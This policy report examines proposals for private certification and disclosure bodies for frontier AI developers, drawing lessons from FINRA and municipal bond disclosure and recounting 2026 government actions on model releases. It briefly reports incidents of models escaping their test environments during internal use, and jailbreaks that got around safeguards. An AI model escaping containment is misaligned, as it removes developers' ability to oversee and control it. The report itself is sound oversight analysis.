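# Private certification and disclosure regimes for frontier AI developers

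## What private certification and disclosure would mean for frontier AI

In a private certification and disclosure regime, a non-governmental body sets safety rules for an industry, collects reports from the companies it covers, and has someone check their claims. Stockbrokers, nuclear plant operators and medical device makers all work under some version of this. During 2026, American politicians, lawyers and technology executives began to argue about building one for the companies that make the most powerful AI models. The mildest version would have developers publish safety reports in a set form, while the strongest would bar them from selling a model in the United States until the private body had approved it.

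By early December 2026, the strongest version of these regimes was still only a plan. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Congress had passed no federal AI law when it left for the midterm elections. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that six large companies had signed a White House accord that promises independent audits, but they did so voluntarily.

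### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. There is disagreement about where to draw the line. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would cover any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only a handful of models on the market had reached when he wrote in July. He wants a capability test to replace this threshold eventually, because the size of a training run is a poor measure of what the model can do. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, prefers to add a financial test. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research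 budget exceeds $1 billion. Thomas's test could therefore cover a startup that Anthropic's would exempt for having too little revenue and research spending. Thomas wants to include startups because the companies subject to the rules would also vote on them.

Suppose a developer trains a model and then runs evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can find and exploit software flaws. If the developer publishes the results or files them with an authority, that is disclosure, even if nobody has checked them. In an audit, outsiders examine whether the company's claims are true and its practices meet a standard. If a body other than the seller then formally states that the model or the company meets the standard, that statement is a certification. Accreditation is a higher body's approval of the auditors or certifiers themselves.

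Proposals for AI often combine jobs such as writing test methods and halting a release. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, objects to this because these jobs require different expertise and face different constitutional limits.

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes rules for an industry and enforces them on its members. A supervised SRO is one whose rules and penalties a government agency can approve, change or overturn. The main example in the AI debate is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

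"Licensing" is a confusing term because it has two senses. A developer can license a model to customers, which means selling them the right to use it, and an authority can license a developer, which means giving it permission to operate. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require the second kind. A company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its right to operate, a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority, and every charter would come up for renewal after ten years. The proposal is still a framework that nobody has introduced as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A private body could have a say over the first kind of licensing by deciding which models customers may buy, without anyone having to charter the developers.

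### How a private body can control sale

A private body cannot forbid a sale on its own authority. It has to draw on power that somebody else holds.

The most direct source of leverage is a statute that compels membership in the self-regulatory organization (SRO). If the law lets only members sell frontier models, an expelled developer can no longer sell them. Cloud hosts and resellers, which stand between many developers and their business customers, can refuse to carry uncertified products. Thomas would have Congress require them to refuse any foreign model that lacks the SRO's certificate. Insurers can decline to cover a developer without a certificate, or charge it more. Large buyers can demand certification in their contracts. The federal government matters most among these buyers, and Thomas points out that the executive branch could tie its purchasing to an SRO's standards before Congress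 acts. Finally, a legislature can offer certified developers some protection from liability, which gives them a better defense in court if their models later cause harm.

Only a statute, whether it binds developers or distributors, makes certification a legal condition of sale. The other levers raise the cost of going uncertified, which a rich enough developer may decide to bear. Competitors who agree to shut out an uncertified rival also risk an antitrust suit. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article on self-regulatory organizations for AI, identifies antitrust as the central legal constraint on private governance of this kind.

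Control over sale also can't prevent the damage a model does before anyone buys it, a limit that matters more for AI than for most products. Frazier cites recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments while developers were running them internally. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, raises the case of a government that builds a powerful model for military use and has no interest in selling it to Americans. Thomas would require models for internal use to pass safety evaluations too. That would take a statute, because no distributor or customer stands between a developer and its own staff.

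### The summer of 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners." This access period comes before the first outside partners receive the model, which is earlier than the wider release that press accounts often described.

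The order also contains a disclaimer that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The disclaimer only withholds a new power, though White House officials have treated it as a ban on licensing. Another clause preserves the agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and put the company's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls. Anthropic would need a license for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A source in the administration told Axios that officials had first tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. The controls applied to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the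 country, including those employed by Anthropic. The company switched off both models for all its customers.

Anthropic and the government gave different accounts of the problem. The official told Axios that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, or found a way around its safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics. As far as it could tell, the concern was a narrow jailbreak of Fable that had turned up minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic did not dispute that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wanted a statutory process with clear rules and a technical basis. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week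 government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised at the same time to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed but objected to the arrangement as a long-term default. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company sent customer names to officials, who gave feedback. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, then tested the model further, and OpenAI set the public launch for July 9. When Axios described this as a green light in a later *Scoop* (2026), a White House official replied that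 "no such permission is required or granted."

Within a month the government had kept two companies' best models from most of their customers, once by legal order and once by request, while maintaining that it did not license models. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that this amounted to licensing without published criteria or a way to appeal.

Thomas had proposed a supervised SRO in April, before these events, but the idea had a new audience by mid-July. By then the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a call for outside testing of frontier models, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* noted. They disagreed about who should oversee it. Amodei wanted a federal agency with power to block a release, OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted an international forum, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body like FINRA. Days later, Bloomberg reported, in an article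 carried by Claims Journal (2026), that the administration was weighing a FINRA-like body of its own, though the tests, the funding and the SEC's role were all still unclear. Kahn suggests the approach appealed for political reasons, because the administration had repeatedly ruled out an AI licensing regime, and an arm's-length private body funded by developers would let it have models tested without requiring licenses or paying for the tests.

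### The usual case for a private body, and against it

Supporters tend to begin with pay. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, far more than Congress lets agencies offer civil servants. A private body can pay that much, borrow staff from developers to keep its knowledge current, and draft technical rules faster than an agency. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a government regulator the same freedoms, but says it has repeatedly done so for self-regulatory organizations (SROs) and never for a direct regulator. He also argues that a private board would be more independent, now that the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will.

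The promise of speed is the weakest part of the case for private certification. The Constitution limits how far Congress can hand coercive power to private parties. Frazier concludes that the more a private body can do to an unwilling company, the more closely an agency has to supervise it, and supervision brings approvals, appeals and delay. A body that only publishes test methods can move quickly, but one that can keep a model off the market will probably have to wait for a government agency on those decisions.

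Private expertise is also limited for some of the most important tests, which concern cyberattacks and biological weapons and whose results may be secret. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer contends that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. The bill he introduced in November would send covered models to the NSA for a mandatory 30-day review, which could be extended by another 30 days.

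The most common objection to a private body is capture, in which an overseer serves the industry it is meant to oversee. The body might go easy on the companies that fund it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares developers who fund their own evaluators to bond issuers who pay for their own credit ratings, a practice that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The body might also write rules that only the largest developers can afford to follow. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process, as Axios observes, while most startups and open-source developers do not. Both problems could occur at once, with lenient inspections for members and rules that keep other developers out.

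The other long-standing complaint is that sanctions are weak. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former enforcement chief at FINRA, who has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. A fine of that size would matter even less to Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May. A developer can also leave a voluntary scheme. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told reporters he saw the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but insisted on independent audits and a precise roadmap to a mandatory system. Excluding a developer from the market would hurt it, but courts are likely to demand more government involvement for that penalty than for any other.

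How far any of these arguments holds depends on the particular body, and people use the phrase "a FINRA for AI" for very different ones. Six questions help to tell such regimes apart, in AI or in any other industry:

1. Who must take part? The law may bind every seller or leave the choice to volunteers, and the definition of a frontier developer decides who escapes.
2. Who writes the rules? Members may write them, or an independent board, or a government agency, and one of these may hold a veto over another.
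3. Who checks? The inspectors may work for the body itself, for an auditing firm, for a rival company or for the state.
4. Who pays? It matters most whether the checker's income depends on the company under inspection.
5. What does a company file, and who reads it? A report that any customer can open puts a different pressure on the company from one that goes only to a regulator.
6. What happens to a developer that fails? It may lose the right to sell, pay a fine, face bad publicity, or carry on as before.

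## FINRA: a private body that decides who may sell securities

FINRA is a private non-profit corporation, but a brokerage that wants to do business with the American public must join it and obey its rules. FINRA can fine or suspend a member, and a firm it expels can no longer sell securities to the public. People who propose a private gatekeeper for AI models usually have this power in mind.

The Maloney Act of 1938 let associations of brokers register with the SEC and discipline their own members under its supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the following year. Brokers did not have to join at first, but staying out was expensive because NASD members could deny outsiders the discounts they gave each other. In 1983 Congress made membership mandatory for brokers who deal with the public. The NASD became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the part of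 the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms.

### Getting in

FINRA licenses both firms and the people who work for them. A new firm files a membership application. If FINRA approves it, federal law requires a first examination of the firm within six months, according to Reese's *Strengthening Our Exam Program Through Innovation and Transparency*. A person who wants to sell securities takes an introductory exam and then another for the specific job. The employer files one form to register that person and another when the person leaves, so each broker's record carries over from firm to firm. FINRA processed 1.65 million of these forms in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). It also gave more than 322,000 exams, some on behalf of other regulators.

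FINRA licenses the sellers of securities and does not decide whether a company's shares are a good investment. Most of the AI proposals, by contrast, would have the private body test the product itself.

In 2025 FINRA had 3,184 member firms, which employed more than 630,000 registered people. Of these firms, 2,832 were small, with no more than 150 registered people each, and only 155 had 500 or more. During the year 163 firms left and 98 joined. FINRA expelled only one, so nearly all the departures had other causes, such as mergers or the cost of technology and compliance.

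### The board and the money

FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) describes a board of 22 to 25 seats. The chief executive has one seat, the industry has ten, and public governors fill the rest. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with small firms choosing three, large firms three, and mid-size firms one. In April 2026 there were 156 large firms and 2,847 small ones, so a large firm's vote counts for about 18 times as much as a small firm's. The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public ones from candidates recommended by its nominating committee.

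On June 30, 2026, the board had 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a broker-dealer or a self-regulatory organization, according to FINRA, but past relationships are allowed. The 12 included a former chief financial officer of Piper Sandler, an investment bank, and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley. Two others had run the SEC division that oversees trading.

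FINRA's board may not keep its public majority. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to approve an industry majority. The outlet traces the public majority to a 1996 SEC enforcement action against the NASD, so the change would undo a remedy for an earlier failure of self-regulation. It is a minor outlet, however, and its claim needs checking against the filing.

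FINRA takes no money from taxpayers. In 2025 it had operating revenue of $1.66 billion and expenses of $1.72 billion, about two-thirds of them for staff. Regulatory fees from member firms supplied 60 percent of the revenue. Another 23 percent came from charges for particular services, such as exams and advertising reviews, and 17 percent from contracts, including work for stock exchanges. For 2026, FINRA's *Financial Reports and Policies* projects operating revenue of $1.62 billion. Much of the fee income depends on trading volume and on what member firms earn, so FINRA has more to spend when the industry does well. FINRA has to file new fees with the SEC.

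FINRA also has a $2.3 billion reserve, built mainly by selling its stake in Nasdaq, the stock market that the NASD once owned. In 2025 it rebated $150 million to its members, nearly twice that year's $77.6 million in fines. FINRA keeps fines out of its operating budget and ignores them when it sets pay, so its staff have little financial incentive to impose them.

The worry that FINRA will be too lenient with the firms that fund it is harder to dismiss. Compulsory membership helps, because a firm that dislikes a strict inspector cannot take its fees to a more lenient one. But members as a group still elect governors, sit on committees, and press for lower fees and lighter rules.

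### How a rule becomes binding

A new rule usually begins with FINRA's staff, who consult committees of member firms and often publish a draft for comment. The board must then authorize the proposal before FINRA files it with the SEC, which publishes it and invites comments again. According to FINRA (2026), the SEC generally has up to 240 days after publication to approve or reject a proposal. One pending proposal, on what brokers may do outside their main jobs, has drawn more than 2,000 comments.

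The SEC took at least five and a half months to approve a recent change to FINRA's advertising rules. FINRA had long barred brokers, with narrow exceptions, from telling clients what return they might expect on an investment. By April 2026 it had asked the SEC to let it relax the ban. FINRA amended the proposal on June 30, and the SEC took comments on the new version until July 28 (FINRA 2026). The SEC approved the change on October 15, according to Mondaq's *FINRA Opens The Door To Projected Returns*, but brokers still had to wait for FINRA to announce a starting date. The process took this long even though the change brought brokers closer to what investment advisers could already do. An AI body under similar supervision would face the delay that Frazier predicts.

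Besides approving or rejecting FINRA's rules, the SEC can rewrite one it dislikes or add one that FINRA refuses to write. Thomas points out that the SEC may "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any SRO it supervises.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has less power over the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the private body that sets reliability standards for the power grid, than the SEC has over FINRA. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular problem and send back one it finds inadequate. It cannot write the standard itself, whereas the SEC could write the provisions missing from a FINRA rule. Thomas notes that FERC also cannot impose any consequence for an inadequate response. If NERC proposes a standard that barely addresses the problem, FERC can only return it and ask again, while the grid continues to run under the old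 standard.

According to Thomas, the SEC rarely edits FINRA's rules. Its power to do so still gives FINRA a reason to act, because the industry would rather write its own rules than have the SEC write them. But a politically motivated SEC could use the same power to take over the drafting entirely.

### Examinations, penalties and appeals

FINRA's own employees inspect about 1,000 firms a year and visit riskier firms more often, according to Reese, who runs the examination program. In 2025, FINRA also carried out more than 6,500 examinations and investigations that had a specific cause. Its computers scan hundreds of billions of market events a day for signs of manipulation. FINRA can refer possible fraud or insider trading to the SEC or to law enforcement, and it did so 1,729 times in 2025.

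FINRA's Rule 8210 requires a firm under investigation to hand over the information FINRA demands. If investigators find an apparent violation, they pass the case to the enforcement department. Before bringing charges, the department can send a "Wells notice," a letter that describes the likely charges and invites the firm to reply. The firm can then settle, or contest the case before a hearing panel that sometimes includes people from other member firms. A firm that loses can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which has members from inside and outside the industry, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

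The SEC's decisions in these appeals also settle how far FINRA's powers reach. In May 2026, the SEC ruled that FINRA can still compel testimony after sending a Wells notice, according to Soto and Bustillo's *How Wells Notice Ruling Signals Future Of SEC Enforcement* (2026).

Most of the severe penalties fall on individuals. In 2025 FINRA barred 187 people from the industry and suspended another 235, while it suspended four firms and expelled one. It also ordered $17.1 million in restitution to customers. FINRA's *Key Statistics* lists 19 expulsions of firms and about 1,100 bars on individuals from 2020 to 2024. FINRA can expel a few of its more than 3,000 member firms because their customers have plenty of other brokers to go to, but expelling one of a handful of frontier developers would be much harder.

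### How well it works

These totals do not show whether FINRA is strict enough. It might expel few firms because the threat of expulsion deters misconduct, or because the regulator is reluctant to carry out that threat.

The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used the employment and disciplinary histories that FINRA publishes to follow financial advisers across the United States from one employer to the next. They counted events such as customer settlements and regulatory penalties as misconduct. Advisers with a record of misconduct were far more likely than other advisers to commit new misconduct. Employers often dismissed advisers after misconduct, but many soon found work at another firm in the industry, and the firms that hired them tended to already employ more people with records.

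This casts doubt on relying mainly on disclosure, because the records were public and both customers and employers could have looked them up. The study has no comparison group of brokers under a government regulator, so it doesn't show whether an agency would have done better. It also misses any misconduct that nobody reported.

Kahn reports a more direct criticism of FINRA from SLCG Economic Consulting. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" to warn investors, but it labeled none in the first year. SLCG found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label, based on customer complaints, regulatory history and ties to brokers from expelled firms. SLCG advises securities litigation firms. It used only public information, and FINRA may have known things that cleared some of the 13. Even so, it seems unlikely that none of the more than 3,000 firms FINRA covers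 deserved the label.

Formal enforcement has also become less common. FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates* reports that new disciplinary actions fell 14.4 percent in 2025. The law firm CSG Law estimates the fall at about 23 percent, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire*. Fines rose that year only because of a $26 million fine against Robinhood Securities, without which the total would have been 15 percent lower than in 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. By June 2026, someone from Robinhood Markets, the parent company, held one of the industry seats on FINRA's board.

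Brian Rubin, a securities lawyer who helped write the analysis behind those figures on fines, gives some innocent explanations for the decline: the stock market has done well, there are fewer brokers, and FINRA has been settling more problems informally. There is also a dispute about how much formal actions against small firms have increased. FINRA denies a claim that they have risen by 90 percent since 2020, though it accepts a "far more modest" increase.

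In 2026 FINRA made its examinations lighter for many firms. Certain lower-risk firms will now go six years between examinations, up from a maximum of four. FINRA tells firms in advance which quarter their examination will fall in, and they can ask for written preliminary findings before it ends. FINRA had already cut its data requests by 12 percent in 2025. It has also expanded a program that lets firms correct some problems without a formal review.

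Reese argues that these changes free examiners to concentrate on riskier firms, and that FINRA will keep monitoring the others between visits. That is reasonable if FINRA can tell which firms are risky. If it misjudges one, that firm could go six years without a close inspection. FINRA's staff also shrank from about 4,200 to 3,700 during 2025.

On June 30, 2026, FINRA published an outside review of its enforcement program by Paul Eckert, a law professor, and Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner. They held dozens of meetings with FINRA's staff, member firms, defense lawyers, state regulators and investor advocates. The review makes 24 recommendations, according to WilmerHale's *Report From FINRA Enforcement External Review* (2026). Hedge Fund Law Report's *FINRA Report Urges Stronger Due Process and Transparency* describes several of them, including a forum where firms could challenge demands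 for information, wider use of the Wells process and a time limit on bringing cases. FinTech Global gives the proposed limit as five years.

Eckert and Paredes (2026), in *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program*, also argue that case counts are an imperfect measure of success and that FINRA should carefully consider alternatives to formal action. They say they did not set out to recommend more or less enforcement, but many of their proposals would give accused firms more protection, and some would probably slow cases down.

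The review barely addresses whether FINRA catches enough misconduct. It was based on the reviewers' own judgment, with no data analysis or audit, and its scope excluded examinations and hearings. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, welcomed the report and promised a public enforcement manual, but did not commit FINRA to every recommendation.

### Whether a private body may hold this power

The constitutional objection to FINRA begins with the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving government power to private parties unless a public authority stays in control. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. Congress then passed a law that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve or change. The Court upheld it in *Sunshine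 Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the commission.

FINRA's defenders rely on the same reasoning. FINRA's proposed rules have no force until the SEC approves them, and the SEC can review the penalties FINRA imposes. Thomas adds that some courts have suggested that a supervisor must be able to edit a private body's rules as well as approve them. On that view, FINRA's rules may be lawful partly because the SEC can rewrite them, and an AI body with a supervisor as weak as FERC would be easier to challenge in court.

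FINRA's penalties are harder to defend than its rules when they take effect before the SEC has reviewed them. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, FINRA was trying to expel Alpine, a brokerage, through an expedited process. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that FINRA could not expel it before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until then.

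The ruling was preliminary and fairly narrow. It allowed FINRA to continue its disciplinary case against Alpine and did not strike down FINRA or self-regulation in general. But it required a government decision before FINRA's most severe penalty could take effect, and an AI body could face the same requirement if other courts follow the reasoning.

Opponents have since made a broader argument. The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free markets and limited government, filed a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC* in the summer of 2026. Its lawyer Zac Morgan summarizes the case against FINRA in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026). He relies on the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which governs how federal officers are appointed. The president appoints the most important officers with the Senate's consent, and Congress can let the president appoint lesser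 ones alone. FINRA's staff examine firms and enforce federal securities law. Morgan regards this as the work of federal officers, but none of the staff were appointed in either of these ways. He concludes that FINRA is unconstitutional and that an AI version would be too.

SEC approval is a weaker answer to this argument than to the nondelegation one, because Morgan objects to who does the work before a case reaches the SEC. FINRA decides which firms to investigate and what to charge them with, and many cases end in a settlement that the SEC never hears on appeal. A defender can reply that FINRA's staff are private employees and that the SEC's commissioners, whom the president appoints, make the final decision. An AI statute could meet part of Morgan's objection by letting the supervising agency bring its own cases, as Thomas proposes, though the private staff would still carry out most of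 the examinations.

Morgan and Thomas also disagree about presidential control. Thomas favors a private board partly because the president could not remove its members. Morgan thinks that people who enforce federal law must answer to the president, so a board that satisfied Morgan would lack the independence Thomas wants.

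## Municipal bonds: disclosure filed with a private body as a condition of sale

States, cities and school districts borrow money by selling municipal bonds, and non-profit hospitals and colleges often borrow through them. Investors hold more than $4 trillion of these bonds, according to the SEC's *PRA Supporting Statement for Rule 15c2-12* (2025). Anyone can look up a borrower's finances on Electronic Municipal Market Access (EMMA), a free public database. The Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board (MSRB), the self-regulatory organization that writes rules for municipal bond dealers, runs EMMA and receives the borrowers' filings.

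The MSRB has no power to make the borrowers file. They file because of an SEC rule on underwriters, the securities firms that buy new bond issues and resell them to investors. Rule 15c2-12 forbids an underwriter to handle most issues of $1 million or more unless it has reasonably determined that the issuer has promised, in a written contract, to keep investors informed through EMMA. The sale requires only this promise, and the filings come later, when investors already own the bonds.

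### Why the duty falls on the seller

The Tower Amendment of 1975 bars the SEC and the MSRB from requiring an issuer to file documents with them before a sale. The MSRB also may not require issuers to supply information, either directly or through a dealer. In *Tower Amendment*, the National Association of Bond Lawyers defends these limits as a check on federal overreach into the affairs of states and cities.

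The SEC can still regulate underwriters, as the 1995 law journal article *New SEC Amendments Mandate Secondary Market Disclosure for Municipal Issuers* explains. In 1989 it required them to obtain and review the issuer's offering document, and in 1994 it added the ban on selling bonds for issuers who have not promised continuing disclosure. FINRA's *Notice To Members 95-23* gives a practical reason for regulating through dealers: they are the link between issuers and investors. The MSRB therefore receives filings under an SEC rule that it could not have written itself.

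The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, later studied ways to improve municipal disclosure. The Bond Buyer's *GAO* reports that SEC and MSRB staff did not support wholesale repeal of the Tower Amendment, but told investigators that Congress might have to act before the two bodies could set disclosure requirements for issuers. No comparable statute protects AI developers. Congress could order American developers to file directly, so it would need to work through distributors mainly for foreign developers that are harder to reach.

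### What issuers file, and who checks it

Before a sale, the underwriter must obtain and review the "official statement," which describes the bonds and the issuer's finances. The final version must also list any material failure by the issuer, in the previous five years, to keep an earlier disclosure promise. Under the rule's text, in eCFR's *Municipal securities disclosure*, the issuer's contract must then cover four kinds of filing:

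- financial information every year, by a date that the contract sets
- audited financial statements, when they are available
- notice of any of 16 listed events, within ten business days
- notice that the issuer has missed the deadline for its annual information.

The 16 listed events include missed payments, draws on emergency reserves, changes in credit rating and bankruptcy. Seven must be reported only "if material," which the issuer judges. An issuer must always report a missed payment or a rating change. The SEC added two events in 2018 because more issuers were borrowing directly from lenders, and bondholders might not learn of the new debts.

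The rule does not apply to bonds in units of at least $100,000 that an underwriter sells to no more than 35 sophisticated investors who are not buying to resell. For bonds that mature within 18 months, the issuer must promise event notices but not annual information.

The MSRB's *Electronic Municipal Market Access (EMMA®) Functionality* states that the board "does not conduct an evaluative analysis" of these filings for accuracy or completeness and that the submitter is responsible for both. EMMA displays some measures of how promptly an issuer files, but the MSRB warns that these are not a judgment on whether the issuer has kept its contract.

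The underwriter does some of the checking. Selling a bond implicitly recommends it, so the SEC expects the underwriter to have a reasonable basis for believing the key claims in the official statement. If the contract calls for audited accounts, an auditor examines those. But the rule doesn't require anyone to check that an issuer has reported every event after the sale. Dealers who later recommend the bonds need only have procedures for receiving the notices that issuers do file.

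### What the SEC found about compliance

In 2012 the SEC reported that issuers' failure to keep their disclosure promises was a major problem for investors. In March 2014 it launched the Municipalities Continuing Disclosure Cooperation initiative, which invited issuers and underwriters to report their own violations in return for lenient settlements.

In the typical case, an issuer missed filings it had promised, then sold new bonds with an official statement that misrepresented its filing record. The missed filings broke a contract, but the false statement also broke federal securities law, which the SEC could enforce. An underwriter that sold the new bonds without adequately checking the issuer's claim was also liable.

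The SEC charged the first 36 underwriters in June 2015 (SEC, 2015) and the last in February 2016 (SEC, 2016). The 72 firms charged had about 96 percent of the municipal underwriting market. In August 2016, the SEC charged 71 issuers and other borrowers over bonds sold from 2011 to 2014 (SEC, 2016). Including a California school district that had settled in 2014, the total was 144 respondents. Those charged in 2015 and 2016 settled without admitting or denying the findings.

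| Round | Charged | Civil penalties |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | 36 underwriters | $9.29 million |
| September 2015 | 22 underwriters | More than $4 million |
| February 2016 | 14 underwriters | $4.58 million |
| August 2016 | 71 issuers and other borrowers | None |

The SEC based each underwriter's penalty on the number and size of the offerings involved, up to a cap that depended on the firm's size. Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan each paid $500,000, the largest penalty. Addleman (2016), in *SEC MCDC Enforcement Initiative Update*, puts the underwriters' total at more than $17 million, an average of roughly $250,000. The firms also had to hire independent consultants to review how they checked municipal offerings. The SEC did not fine the 71 issuers and other borrowers, largely because local taxpayers would probably have paid, according to Haynes Boone's *SEC MCDC Enforcement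 Initiative Update*. The borrowers had to bring their filings up to date, adopt new procedures and disclose the settlement in later offerings.

These figures show that firms across nearly the whole market had failed to catch at least some false claims. They do not show how common false statements were, because violators reported themselves and the 96 percent is the market share of the firms involved, which may have sold many other bonds with accurate statements. Leslie Norwood of the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, which represents dealers, responded by calling for work on a better disclosure system, according to The Bond Buyer's *14 Underwriters Pay $4.58M to Settle Disclosure Violations Under MCDC*.

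An issuer's claims about its filing history should have been among the easier ones to verify, because the filings were public and an underwriter could have compared them with the official statement. This was harder for the years before EMMA, when issuers sent filings to several repositories, but that cannot excuse every failure to check. A repository makes it possible to check filings, but someone still needs a strong enough reason to do so.

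The SEC says the initiative improved compliance. Others, citing a study of filings before and after the initiative, have suggested that it may have discouraged disclosure. A contributor to NABL's *The Bond Lawyer* (2025) disputes that interpretation, so the initiative's longer-term effect is uncertain.

### Public and confidential filing

Investors, journalists and rivals can read a filing on EMMA, so an issuer has reason to be careful about what it claims, but also to leave out anything sensitive. A company may be more candid in a confidential filing, but the public then depends on the recipient to read it and act.

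FINRA receives confidential filings on private placements, which are sales of securities that the seller has not registered with the SEC. FINRA's *5123. Private Placements of Securities* requires a brokerage to file the offering documents within 15 days of the first sale, or to notify FINRA that it used none. The rule exempts sales made only to institutions and certain other sophisticated buyers. According to FINRA's *Firm Guidance*, software screens every filing and staff examine some further. The offering does not need FINRA's approval, and under this rule FINRA may first see the documents after someone has bought the securities. A brokerage that sells its own securities, however, must file before it offers them.

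So FINRA reviews these confidential filings, although nobody reviews the public ones on EMMA. Its reviewers still work with incomplete information, because the form lets a brokerage answer "unknown" to most questions. FINRA's *Private Placement Information* counts 7,838 filings from 2023 to 2025, and the maximum offering amount was unknown in 955 of them. Over the same period, issuers reported 98,839 offerings to the SEC under the main exemption from registration. Most involved no broker or were sold only to institutions, so FINRA sees only a small part of the market.

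In May 2026 FINRA began to publish totals from these filings, which it had previously kept for regulatory use. *FINRA Publishes Private Placement Data* (Hirshberg, 2026) notes that filings by brokerages selling their own or an affiliate's securities rose from 37 in 2023 to 340 in 2025. Researchers can now spot such trends, but investors still cannot look up FINRA's file on a particular offering.

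AI regimes face the same choice between publishing disclosures and keeping them confidential, and Google's plan for a self-regulatory body would keep audit reports confidential. The case for secrecy is good when a report explains how to get around a model's safeguards, since attackers could use it, but much weaker for the date of a test or the name of the organization that ran it.

### What AI developers disclose now

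The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an academic project that scores developers out of 100 on what they reveal about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or their steps to reduce those risks. It concludes that disclosure depended mainly on each company's priorities, although some state laws now require frontier developers to publish safety information.

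Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* finds that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine on questions about how they build their models. Business customers may be demanding more information, but four companies are too few to establish that.

The index also depends partly on what companies choose to submit. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their own models. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. A high score means a company has disclosed a lot, whether or not anyone has checked it. The scores also describe models that are now old, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

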